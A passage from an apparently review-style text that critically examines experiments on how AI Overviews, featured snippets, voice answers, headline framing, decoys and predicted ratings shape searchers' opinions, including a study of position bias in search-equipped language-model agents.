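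A typical results page favours "it helps", so it will usually point to the right answer when a treatment works. Pages that mostly dismiss an effective treatment made up half of the misleading pages in the experiment, but they are probably much rarer in real searches. The overall accuracy figures are therefore less relevant to real searches than the figures for useless treatments, where accuracy fell from 38 to 10 per cent.

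A search engine could reduce such errors even if its ranking did not cause them. Pogacar and colleagues argue that engines need some form of automated curation, because people can't rely on their own ability to judge sources. They also suggest that researchers who score search engines give incorrect documents a negative value, because an incorrect document can undo the benefit of a correct one. The usual measures give an irrelevant document a value of zero, since it only wastes the reader's time.

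## Answer boxes and AI summaries above the results

Someone who asks Google whether raw milk is healthy may now get an answer before any links. In 2014, Google began showing featured snippets, which are boxes above the results that give a short answer quoted from a web page. In 2024, it introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that combine several sources.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and checked the results in 243 countries. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced an overview rose from 42 to 67 per cent. The queries came from existing collections, so these shares may not match everyday use. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, examined the actual searches of 900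 US adults in March 2025 and found that only about 18 per cent of the searches produced an overview.

### What a single answer decides

With a ranked list, users have to choose links, compare them and reach a conclusion themselves. With a written answer, the search engine selects the sources, states a conclusion and puts it where people look first. When an experimenter adds an answer to a page, selection, wording and position all change together, so the experimenter needs further conditions to find out which of them mattered.

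In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real queries to several search systems to study selection and wording. Wikipedia influenced the AI answers more than its share of the cited material would predict, while social media and forum pages influenced them less, by up to 22 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5 per cent of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5 per cent when it searched the web first, and 1.0 per cent in AI Overviews. The researchers conclude that search-based answers lose caution but keep their confident language. Their figures only partly support this, because words expressing certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0 per cent to 0.7 per cent with web search and 0.5 per cent in AI Overviews. The researchers also compared the answers with one another,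 not with their source pages, so the counts can't show that summarising removed a source's caution.

Two answers on one page may conflict. Huang and colleagues report that *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, found that the overview and the featured snippet disagreed on 33 per cent of queries.

### Answer boxes and a simulated voice assistant

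Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, extended the election experiments to single answers. As before, Americans who knew little about Australian politics used a mock search engine and chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. The answer boxes were blunt, and one began by stating that Gillard was "the better candidate", then quoted a web page in her favour.

In the first experiment, 421 people saw rankings that favoured one candidate, and about half of them also saw a box favouring the same candidate. Manipulation power, the percentage increase in people choosing the favoured side, was 44.1 per cent without the box and 48.7 per cent with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. The box did reduce the average number of results people opened, from 4.25 to 3.35.

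Epstein and colleagues suspected that the biased rankings had left little room for a further shift, so in the second experiment, with 177 people, the results alternated between the candidates and only the answer box favoured one of them. Manipulation power was 38.6 per cent, or about 19 people in every 100 if support starts evenly split.

The box alone seems almost as powerful as a biased ranking by this measure, but not on the 11-point scale of voting preference. On that scale, people moved 0.89 points towards the favoured candidate with only a biased box, compared with 1.96 points with only a biased ranking. Many participants started near the middle of the scale, where a small shift in preference is enough to change a forced choice. Ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not shift significantly towards the favoured one, probably because the box contained little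 information about either quality.

The third experiment replaced the results page with a simulated voice assistant named Dyslexa, which answered questions about two other Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. The 1,138 participants chose their questions from a list of ten. The answers in the two biased versions were nearly identical except that the names were swapped. In one version, Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States and Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. In the other, their positions were reversed.

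| Answers heard | Manipulation power | Shift on the 11-point scale | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8% | 1.09 | 4.9% |
| Four, all for one side | 59.5% | 2.42 | 23.5% |
| Four, one for the other side | 59.2% | 1.48 | 5.1% |
| Six, all for one side | 65.8% | 2.46 | 40.7% |
| Six, one for the other side | 50.0% | 2.06 | 7.1% |

A spoken answer has no rank, so position cannot explain these shifts, and they may not reflect a cognitive bias either. An American who hears that one candidate wants closer ties with the United States has a sensible reason to prefer him. The two versions can't both be true, so the assistant misinformed at least some participants, but those participants may have reasoned well from what they heard. The experiment shows that people with almost no other information will believe a confident answer.

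### Featured snippets on health and debated topics

*Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) used questions with known answers. Its 96 British participants each judged four treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag, before and after seeing a results page. One page had ten ordinary results. The other three had a featured snippet above nine ordinary results. One snippet was correct, one was incorrect, and one contradicted the answer the participant had just given. Every page had a balance of correct and incorrect results, and participants could not open any of them.

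The last two columns of the table follow from the published test statistics.

| Top of the page | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% | 10 people | 14 people |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 24 | 10 |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 4 | 33 |
| Snippet contradicting the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% | 23 | 29 |

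A single incorrect snippet cut the share of right answers almost in half. When a snippet contradicted a participant's answer, more than half of the participants changed it, compared with a quarter on the page without a snippet. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but only because about as many people switched to a right answer as to a wrong one.

The published p-values are too small, apparently because the tests count every answer ten times, once for each result that the participant rated for credibility. If each answer counts once, the p-value is about 0.03 for the correct snippet and still far below 0.001 for the incorrect one. The changes in overall accuracy on the other two pages could be due to chance.

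Participants were also no more sceptical of incorrect snippets than of correct ones. Their average confidence rose to 4.89 on a seven-point scale after both kinds. They rated the incorrect snippets as more credible, but this may reflect how the texts were written, since there was only one correct and one incorrect text for each treatment.

A second experiment used questions without an established answer. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, recruited 182 people with mild opinions on school uniforms, intellectual property rights or whether obesity is a disease. For each topic, the same four articles, two supporting each side, always filled the top four places, but the researchers varied which one came first and appeared as a snippet. The remaining results alternated between the sides.

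On a seven-point scale, opinions rose by 0.55 points on average when the snippet was in favour and fell by 0.28 when it was against. The gap of 0.83 points corresponds to an effect size of d = 0.70. In the 2021 experiment by Draws and colleagues, which also used people with mild opinions, five results in a row favouring one side produced a gap of 0.67 points. The comparison is loose, but one boxed answer may influence people about as much as a ranking that strongly favours one side.

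Only 18 per cent of participants in the snippet experiment clicked on anything, and the snippet received just over half of all clicks. Most people therefore formed their opinions from the page itself. Since the available articles were the same in every condition, the gap must come from how the page presented them. But the article chosen for the snippet gained a box, a longer excerpt and first place together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

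Bink and colleagues also sorted people's reasons into seven kinds, such as moral or economic. Of the 99 people who had not used the snippet's kind of argument before seeing it, 32 per cent used it afterwards. The researchers compared this with the one in seven (14 per cent) expected if every kind were equally likely. The comparison is weak because some kinds of argument come up far more often than others on a given topic, and the study had no group without a snippet to show how often people would use each kind anyway.

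### One-sided AI summaries

The largest of these experiments, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested summaries in the style of AI Overviews. Yiwei Xu, Saloni Dash and colleagues preregistered it, recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025 and published the results that November.

Each participant looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. The researchers used GPT-4o to write summaries of about 100 words from these results, instructing it to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The page had five versions, each seen by about 400 people. Four had a benefit or harm summary at the top or in the middle, and the fifth had no summary.

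The participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one attitude score. Participants also said how likely they were to do certain things, such as drink raw milk, and whether they supported a related policy. Nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the results are differences between groups rather than changes in individuals.

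Average attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable after a benefit summary than without one, and 0.40 points less favourable after a harm summary. The table gives these and the other differences as Cohen's d. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05 after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs none | Harm summary vs none | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
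|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25* | −0.27* | 0.10 | −0.17* |
| Intention | 0.09 | −0.21* | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Policy support | 0.04 | −0.23* | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes. This is true when the two kinds of summary are analysed together, but benefit summaries alone had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. The effects of the two kinds did not differ significantly in strength, so the study does not show that warnings persuade people more than praise does.

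The d of about 0.25 also looks much smaller than the 0.70 in the second snippet experiment, partly because the two figures measure different things. Bink and colleagues compared snippets in favour with snippets against. The equivalent comparison, between benefit and harm summaries, gives a gap of 0.77 points, or a d of roughly 0.5.

### Content and position

The control group saw no summary, so comparing it with the other groups shows the overall effect of adding a one-sided summary. The comparison can't separate the effects of the presence of AI-written text, the selection of facts and the repetition of one side's case.

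Comparing the benefit and harm groups is a better way to isolate the effect of content. Both groups saw a summary of the same length in the same places, and only the emphasis differed, so the 0.77-point gap between them comes from the content. The control group's average was almost exactly halfway between the two, which suggests that the mere presence of a summary did not push attitudes in either direction.

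The summaries also added no facts to the results below them. People who read the whole page saw the same facts in every group, but they saw one side's facts twice. An exposure effect would explain the gap well, and better than an order effect would, because summaries in the middle of the page also produced it.

Moving a summary from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 points for harms, though only the increase for harms was statistically significant on its own. Partial eta squared was 0.004 for placement, compared with 0.052 for adding a summary. The customary threshold for a small effect is 0.01. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

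These figures imply that the gap in attitudes between benefit and harm summaries was about 1 point at the top of the page and 0.6 in the middle, so most of the influence did not depend on the summary being first. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra influence at the top to anchoring, but it may be that more people read a summary there than one halfway down.

Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about real searches. Participants could not open the results, had not asked the question themselves and typically finished the study in under five minutes. The sources had invented web addresses, so nobody could favour a publisher they trusted. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately used one-sided summaries. A real overview that covers both sides might have little net effect, while one that is wrong could do more harm. A later trial of a search copilot tested the second possibility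 with a deliberately wrong AI overview.

### Familiarity and trust

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic. For each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale, the summaries' effect on attitudes shrank by 0.19 points, and their effect on intentions by about as much. The effect of harm summaries on attitudes did not depend on familiarity.

Trust in AI had the opposite effect. Each extra point of trust increased the effect of benefit summaries on attitudes by 0.25 points. Greater trust also strengthened the effect of harm summaries on intentions and policy support, but not on attitudes.

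The familiarity result fits the earlier experiments on elections and medical treatments, in which people who knew more were harder to sway. The trust result is weaker evidence, because people rated their trust in AI after seeing the page, and a summary they found convincing may have raised it. Xu and colleagues also tested 24 such combinations and found six with a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one.

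### Clicks on real pages

The participants in these experiments had little opportunity or reason to check an answer. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used browsing records to measure how often people check answers in ordinary life. Software on the 900 panellists' devices recorded 91,121 visits to Google results pages in a month.

| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
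|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These findings are associations, because nobody assigned the overviews at random. Google shows them more often for long queries and for questions, and people who ask a question may need only a one-sentence answer. Someone who types "how long to boil an egg" might leave without clicking whether or not an overview appears, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website.

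The researchers partly allowed for this with a statistical model that compared searches of similar length and form and accounted for each person's habits. The odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared. But the model didn't include how easily a few lines could answer the query, which is probably the most important difference. The link between overviews and ending the session was also much weaker for queries that began with a question word. Other things being equal, the odds of leaving these searches were about 18 per cent higher with an overview, compared with about 60 per cent higher for other queries.

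The measurements have gaps too. The researchers reran the March searches on 10 and 11 April to see which ones produced an overview, so some panellists may have seen a different page from the one the researchers recorded. They counted clicks on only the first three cited sources. They treated a session as ended when somebody left the browser for just five seconds.

Earlier research makes it plausible that the answers themselves reduce clicks. In their first answer-box experiment, Epstein and colleagues randomly assigned who saw a box, and people who saw one opened about a fifth fewer results. In *Google the Gatekeeper*, Gleason, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied causal inference methods to 477,485 results pages that 1,756 people had visited, and found that some of the extra components on Google's pages reduced clicks and kept people on the page for longer. Researchers could measure the overview's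 effect directly with a browser extension that hides it in a random half of searches, as Mendler-Dünner's team did with shopping boxes.

Fewer clicks are not necessarily bad for users, because the results page may already have answered their question, which researchers call "good abandonment". In two randomised experiments that Aral and colleagues describe, AI-based search tools halved the time people needed for a task. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary search when the AI was right, but people relied on it too much when it was wrong. In another experiment they describe, links to sources made people trust an AI answer more, even when the links were incorrect or invented. If readers open cited sources in only about 1 per cent of visits, most will not discover such errors.

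### Adding a podcast

AI tools can also turn search results into a spoken, podcast-style conversation. As with a written answer, the tool selects the material and words the conclusion. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, every participant both searched and listened to a podcast, and stated their opinion before the first task, between the two, and after the second.

The paper's main conclusion is that people changed their opinions more when the podcast came first. The evidence for this is poor. The estimate (p = 0.03, d = −0.10) describes a difference between the two groups' opinions at the start, before the order could have affected them. The tests of whether order affected later changes found no significant effect. By the end, 42 per cent of people who listened first and 41 per cent of those who searched first had not changed their opinion.

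The data are more informative about how the podcasts compare with the results pages. The table shows how far each one-sided version moved opinions relative to a neutral version. Positive numbers mean more support. Only the two figures with asterisks had p-values below 0.05.

| Material | Supporting version | Opposing version |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, heard first | +0.64* | −0.44 |
| Podcast, heard after searching | +0.17 | −0.51* |
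| Results page, seen first | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Results page, seen after listening | −0.28 | −0.17 |

All four podcast figures point in the direction the podcast favoured, but only one of the four results-page figures points in the direction the page favoured. Each figure is imprecise, and the second medium always leaned the same way as the first, so people had already heard or read one side's case before reaching the second. Still, as in the experiment on AI summaries, one-sided content moved opinions more reliably than a one-sided order of balanced links did.

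### When the reader of the ranking is an AI

An AI system that searches before it answers also has to work through a ranked list. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether the order of that list affects the answer. The agents are language models that write their own queries, choose which documents to open and then respond.

The researchers invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could already know the answers. One question asked who had directed the "Stellenbrook Symposium" in 2003. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right name, one supporting a wrong name and one neutral document. The document supporting the right name came first in half of the trials, and the one supporting the wrong name came first in the rest. The agent could search or open a document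 up to three times in total.

Researchers have used this same kind of swap to measure position bias in people. Placing the wrong document first increased the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, including 26 points for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 45.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the tenth model, Fable 5, too many responses were missing to establish even the direction of the effect.

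The models went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those 58, but gave it in 43 per cent of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document but still gave the wrong name in 69 per cent of those trials. Some models often declined to choose. GLM-5 did so in 89 per cent of trials, which helps explain why its effect was the smallest.

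When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the relevant documents in full, with no searching, their order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. But this also gave the models more evidence. In the published example, three documents support the right name and two support the wrong one, so a model with all five can go with the majority. An agent that has seen only one document for each name has little basis for choosing between them, so it may go by rank. The documents were also only about 17 words long. Real pages give a model other clues, such as the publisher and date, which could make rank matter less.

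A ranking could affect people who never see it. Suppose an AI search tool looks up raw milk and the first result is an article praising it. The tool opens that article, perhaps stops there, and writes a summary that emphasises the benefits. The user reads the summary and opens none of its sources. On an ordinary results page, a user who distrusts the top link can scroll down, but someone reading a summary can't see the order of the results the tool retrieved.

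The two sets of experiments allow a very rough estimate of how large such an effect might be. Suppose moving an article to the top makes a favourable summary 26 percentage points more likely and an unfavourable one 26 points less likely. If the two kinds of summary produce attitudes 0.77 points apart on the six-point scale, the move shifts average attitudes by about 0.26 × 0.77 = 0.2 points. The same calculation gives about 0.06 points for the least sensitive of the nine models and 0.5 points for the most sensitive. It assumes that order affects summaries of real debates as much as it affects answers about invented symposiums, which may not be true.

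The visible ranking may also differ from the one the AI uses. Huang and colleagues cite an audit of 55,393 trending queries in which nearly 30 per cent of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear among the ordinary results. An auditor who checks only the ordinary results could therefore miss the ranking that shaped the answer. To test how document order affects the AI's answer and, in turn, readers' judgements, researchers would need to control the order in which an AI search tool receives its documents, then show the resulting answers to randomly assigned readers.

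## Headlines, wording and neighbouring items

The wording of a headline or the items shown next to it may influence people even if every result keeps its place on the page. To test for a framing effect, an experimenter could randomly show people one of two headlines for the same article, in the same position. One headline could read "Nine in ten zoo animals survive a transfer" and the other "One in ten zoo animals dies in a transfer".

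A strict test of wording must keep the facts the same, as well as the topic and position. If one headline instead reported that a giraffe had died, readers who thought worse of the zoo would be reacting to that new fact rather than to the wording. The classic experiment that Azzopardi cites meets this condition because it describes the same medical treatments either by how many patients live or by how many die. The one-sided AI summaries of raw milk and fluoridation would fail this test because the benefit and harm versions reported different facts.

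### News headlines and the next query

Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, tested whether the kind of headline people see affects what they search for next. In each of six rounds, 600 US adults typed a news query, saw three headlines from Google News, waited at least five seconds, chose one to read and typed another query.

For every query, the researchers' program fetched the top 50 results and used a language model to sort the headlines by frame. Conflict headlines present a dispute, and strategy headlines describe the tactics people use to win. Human interest headlines tell a personal story, episodic ones report a single event, and thematic ones cover a broader issue or trend. Five groups each saw the top three headlines from one frame, while a control group saw the top three regardless of frame.

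The main outcome was how closely the next query resembled the headline the person had just chosen. A second language model turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

similarity = (h · q) / (|h| × |q|)

Here h is the vector for the headline and q is the vector for the query. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For someone who chooses the headline "Farmers and ministers clash over water limits", the score would be high if they then typed "farm water limits" and low if they typed "football results".

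Across all groups, the next query resembled both the previous query and the chosen headline. Poudel and colleagues used the sizes of the two effects to attribute about 65 per cent of the next query's direction to the previous query and 35 per cent to the headline. But people chose their own headlines, so someone's interest in water limits could explain both the headline they picked and their next query.

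Comparing the groups is more informative, because the researchers assigned the frames at random. People who saw conflict or strategy headlines wrote next queries less similar to their chosen headline than the control group did. The human interest and episodic groups differed in the same direction, but not significantly, and the thematic group matched the control group. Poudel and colleagues suggest that conflict and strategy headlines draw attention to the emotional or ideological side of the news. But the conflict group did not use more emotional words in its queries. The filter may also have taken matching headlines from further down the list, so that people saw stories that fitted their query less well and changed the subject.

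Most queries are too short to classify, so the researchers tested whether a frame carried over by classifying the headlines that the next query returned. Between the first and second queries, the share of conflict headlines rose by 8.9 percentage points more in the conflict group than in the control group. The p-value was 0.015, which is above the significance threshold after correcting for tests of five frames. No other frame clearly carried over.

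Any influence was also brief. The match with the assigned frame did not grow over the six rounds, and the similarity between queries and earlier headlines fell by about 0.005 per round. The session lasted only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show the effect of reading such headlines for months.

The experiment does not meet the strict test, because the researchers filtered real headlines instead of rewording them. For a search about the minimum wage, the conflict group might see news of a strike and the thematic group a report on poverty. Because these headlines report different facts, an exposure effect could explain any difference in later searches. The filter was also imperfect. Episodic headlines averaged only about three per search, so the program must often have filled the gaps with other kinds. A stricter experiment would use several headlines for the same article and show each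 in the same place.

### A results page about biofuels

A results page can also present a scientific controversy as if it were settled. In a preliminary report, *Controversial Search Engine Results*, Novin and Meyers chose biofuels as their topic because few students knew much about them. Biofuels made from crops such as corn are renewable, but they take up farmland and can raise food prices. "Advanced" biofuels, made from algae and other plants that people don't eat, may avoid this problem.

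In a pilot study, 14 people summarised the topic from Google's results, and none mentioned the conflict between food and fuel. The researchers then gave 60 students a mock page of six results that covered the conflict. They placed the result that complicated the issue at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, and also examined the effect of genre, such as whether it was a scientific article. Of these students, 60 per cent described the conflict and 40 per cent mentioned advanced biofuels.

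The rise from none to 60 per cent shows that people rarely write about a controversy that their sources leave out, which is an effect of coverage rather than framing. Excerpt length also seemed to matter. When the text shown for each result grew from 25 words to 100, the usefulness score for the information on advanced biofuels rose from 27 to 69 per cent. The first result did not always get attention, and one student skipped a scientific article about algae because it was too detailed for a beginner.

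Novin and Meyers conclude that order and genre both affected what students wrote. They report that the share describing the conflict rises to 77 per cent "after controlling for" order and genre, but they don't explain the adjustment. Changing the genre also changes the text, and usually some of the facts, so the study isn't a strict test of framing.

In *The Cognitive Biases that Emerge from Search as Learning*, Novin (2021) identifies four biases in the students' behaviour and considers framing the most worrying. Framing influenced 73 per cent of the students but, in a follow-up study, only 47 per cent of 40 experts on the topic. This fits earlier findings that people who know more about a subject are harder to sway. For example, an expert on biofuels can write about competition for farmland whether or not the page mentions it.

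The wording of an assignment can also influence a search. In Novin (2023), *How task frames affect the process and products of inquiry*, students used Google to research mobile phones on campus. Those whose task emphasised health selected and used information differently from those with a neutral task. But students asked about health have good reason to pick pages about health, so the difference isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

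### Classic choice problems in a chatbot

Pilli and Nallur (2026) came closer to the strict test in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. In their preregistered experiment, a chatbot gave 1,648 people choice problems from earlier research.

Three of the problems concerned framing. In one, people chose between two plans for dealing with a deadly disease, with the outcomes described in different ways. In another, they saw the distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes. In the third, they chose between public transport and a car for a ten-mile trip, with or without a message about the environment.

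The other three problems tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever option is described as the current one. They concerned a budget, an investment and a job at one of two colleges. In the job problem, some people read that they already taught at College A and could move to College B, while others read that both colleges were new offers.

Before the problem, some people had a simple conversation, answering yes-or-no questions on a subject such as music. Others had a complex one, in which they had to compare performers and remember details about them, with each performer described by reference to earlier ones ("the same pay as the third"). People found the complex conversation much more mentally demanding (Cohen's d of about 0.9 to 1.1).

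Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The usual labels for small, medium and large effects are the same for h as for d. If 68 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of another choose the same plan, h is about 0.74. An asterisk in the table marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Problem | Earlier study | After simple conversation | After complex conversation |
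|---|---|---|---|
| Disease plans | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.73* |
| Miles or minutes | 0.27* | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Environmental message | 0.68* | 0.23 | 0.57* |
| Budget | 0.78* | 0.78* | 0.79* |
| Investment | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| College job | 1.26* | 0.46* | 0.58* |

Status quo bias appeared clearly in the budget and job problems after both kinds of conversation. Two of the six effects, those for miles or minutes and for the investment, did not replicate at all by the usual test. The miles-or-minutes result is only weak evidence against that effect. After the simple conversation, the effect was slightly larger than in the earlier study, but with only about 49 people per version, the experiment had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect that size. The investment effect was close to zero both times, which is better evidence that it is small or absent.

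Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing, since the disease and environment problems showed significant effects only after the more complex of two conversations. The evidence is weaker than they report, because the published confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for groups of about 44 people, and the tests comparing the two conversations appear to have the same error. A rough recalculation gives p-values of about 0.08 for the disease problem and 0.26 for the environment problem. Their conclusion is plausible, but these data don't establish it.

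The problems also differ in how well they keep the facts fixed, and the disease problem does this best. An environmental message gives people an extra reason to take the bus, and a trip length in minutes includes information about traffic that miles leave out. Someone who already works at College A may picture a home and friends nearby, so staying could be sensible. Similarly, people may keep a preselected search engine because they like it.

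Pilli and Nallur also replaced the participants with language models. When they told GPT-4.1 only that it was a participant in a research study, its answers to the disease problem after the simple conversation showed an effect of 1.77, compared with 0.21 in people. A designer who tested wording on this model alone would badly overestimate how much the wording influences people.

### Decoys among search results

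Changing the items shown next to an option can make it more appealing, even if the option stays the same. Suppose a shop sells a 500 ml bottle of water for $1.19 and a similar-sized bottle of Coke for $1.99. The water is cheaper, but the Coke may taste better, so some customers hesitate. The shop then adds a 250 ml bottle of water for $1.09. Hardly anyone wants it, but it makes the large bottle seem good value, because twice as much water costs only ten cents more.

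If adding a small bottle to the options leads more customers to choose the large bottle over the coke, the small bottle has acted as a decoy and the large bottle is the target. By the usual standard of consistent choice, a customer's preference between the large bottle and the coke shouldn't change, because neither product has changed.

In an experiment that Azzopardi reviews, Eickhoff similarly found that paid relevance assessors rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when an even worse one appeared beside it. Ranking algorithms trained on labels from interfaces designed to trigger such biases performed worse than those trained on labels from a neutral interface.

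Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for decoys in ordinary results pages. They used records from three laboratory studies in which a total of 103 participants had searched with Chinese search engines. Two results on the same page counted as a decoy pair if they met three conditions:

- Their texts were similar but not nearly identical. The cosine similarity had to be in the top 1 per cent for that dataset, but no higher than 0.95.
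- Outside assessors had rated the decoy at least two points less relevant than the target, on a scale with four or five levels.
- They were no more than five places apart, so that both would usually fit on one screen.

The researchers found 2,317 such pairs and compared the targets with similar documents that had no decoy nearby. In the raw data, people clicked the targets significantly more often in only one of the three datasets. When the researchers adjusted for rank, task and person, the odds of a click on a target were higher in all three, by about 24, 44 and 141 per cent. The targets also had higher usefulness scores, but the researchers had given every document that nobody clicked a score of zero, so these scores partly reflect the same clicks.

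A more serious flaw in the comparison is that people may have clicked the targets more often simply because they were more relevant. A target must be at least two points more relevant than its decoy, so every target is fairly relevant by definition. The comparison documents could be up to two points less relevant than the target they resembled, and the statistical model did not adjust for relevance. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show the same target to randomly assigned people, with a decoy beside it for some and an equally poor but dissimilar page for the others.

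In the one dataset with ratings of difficulty, the apparent decoy effect was strong in the three easier tasks and almost absent in the three harder ones. Chen and colleagues use the theory of fast and slow thinking to suggest that hard tasks make people think more carefully. Pilli and Nallur use the same theory to explain the opposite pattern, in which mental effort makes people rely more on intuition. Since the theory can explain either result, it isn't much help in predicting when people's judgements will be biased during a search.

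Chen and colleagues also wanted to measure how vulnerable a search system is to decoys. Simply counting decoy pairs doesn't work, because each pair needs a relevant target, so a system that finds nothing relevant has no pairs. When they tested six retrieval systems on 97 search topics, BM25, an older keyword method, returned the fewest pairs near the top of the list, probably because it found fewer relevant passages. SPLADE++, a newer system, returned the most on one of the two sets of topics.

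They therefore proposed a score called DEJA-VU, which rises when a system returns highly relevant documents and falls when it returns decoy pairs. SPLADE++ was among the best systems by this score even though it returned many decoy pairs, so a good score doesn't mean that a system shows few of them. The penalty also assumes that decoys influence searchers, which the click data don't establish.

### Using attractive photos to promote leaner recipes

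Designers can use presentation to help people as well as to mislead them. In *Exploiting Food Choice Biases for Healthier Recipe Recommendation*, Elsweiler, Trattner and Harvey (2017) tried to steer people towards lower-fat recipes, using dishes from Allrecipes.com.

They first showed students pairs of similar recipes in which one had at least twice as much fat as the other. With only the titles and photos, students identified the fattier recipe 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A second group, who also saw the ingredients, managed 57 per cent. Some photos were misleading. In one pair, the photo of the fattier chicken dish showed vegetables that weren't in the recipe. Although students couldn't reliably tell which recipe had more fat, on average they preferred the fattier one.

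The researchers then trained computer models to predict which recipe in a pair people would like more. One model used only basic properties of the photos, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. Another used the ten most informative features of any kind, including popularity. For the final experiment, they selected 50 pairs that differed greatly in fat and in which a model predicted that people would prefer the leaner recipe. The recipes in a pair typically differed by about 8 grams of fat per 100 grams, or 16 per cent of the recommended daily maximum in an average portion.

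The 138 participants chose the leaner recipe 62 per cent of the time. They chose it in 65 per cent of the pairs selected by the photo model and 59 per cent of the others. Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that a recommender can promote leaner dishes by using people's attraction to good photos, which often leads them to fatty food.

The result shows that a recommender can find pairs in which the leaner dish is more popular, but not that the photos caused this. People may have liked the leaner dish for other reasons, since the recipes in each pair also differed in their titles and ingredients. The participants didn't cook or eat anything, and the researchers didn't ask whether they were happy with their choices. A stricter test would show everyone the same two recipes and vary only the photos, which should be feasible because many recipes on the site have several user-uploaded photos.

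## Predicted ratings that pull users' own ratings

A recommender may show, beside a recipe or film, a prediction of how many stars the user will give it. After the user cooks the dish or watches the film, the site asks for a rating. The recommender then uses that rating to make further predictions for this user and for people with similar tastes.

This feedback loop works well if people's ratings reflect only what they thought of the film. But if the predicted rating acts as an anchor and pulls their own rating towards it, the recommender is partly learning from its own predictions.

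Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), tested whether predicted ratings influence users' own ratings, using films that people had already seen and rated. People who rated a film again without seeing a prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. Others saw a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, and their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

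These people were rating films from memory. Someone who saw a film a year ago may not remember how much they liked it, so they can reasonably treat a prediction based on their own tastes as evidence. Asking people as soon as the film ends is a stronger test of bias, because any pull towards the prediction is then harder to explain as a sensible response to poor memory.

### Television programmes and jokes

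Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang ran this stronger test in three laboratory experiments, described in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, and a 2013 journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* The figures below come from the workshop paper.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, either before the episode or between watching and rating it. Some read that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. A control group saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

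| When the prediction appeared | Average rating after "4.5" | Average rating after "1.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, described as tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The gap of 0.70 stars is a medium to large effect (Cohen's d = 0.71). A prediction shown after the episode had a similar effect (p = 0.63 for the difference), even though it can't have changed how people experienced the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues therefore think the prediction influences people when they are choosing a rating. But with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of timing.

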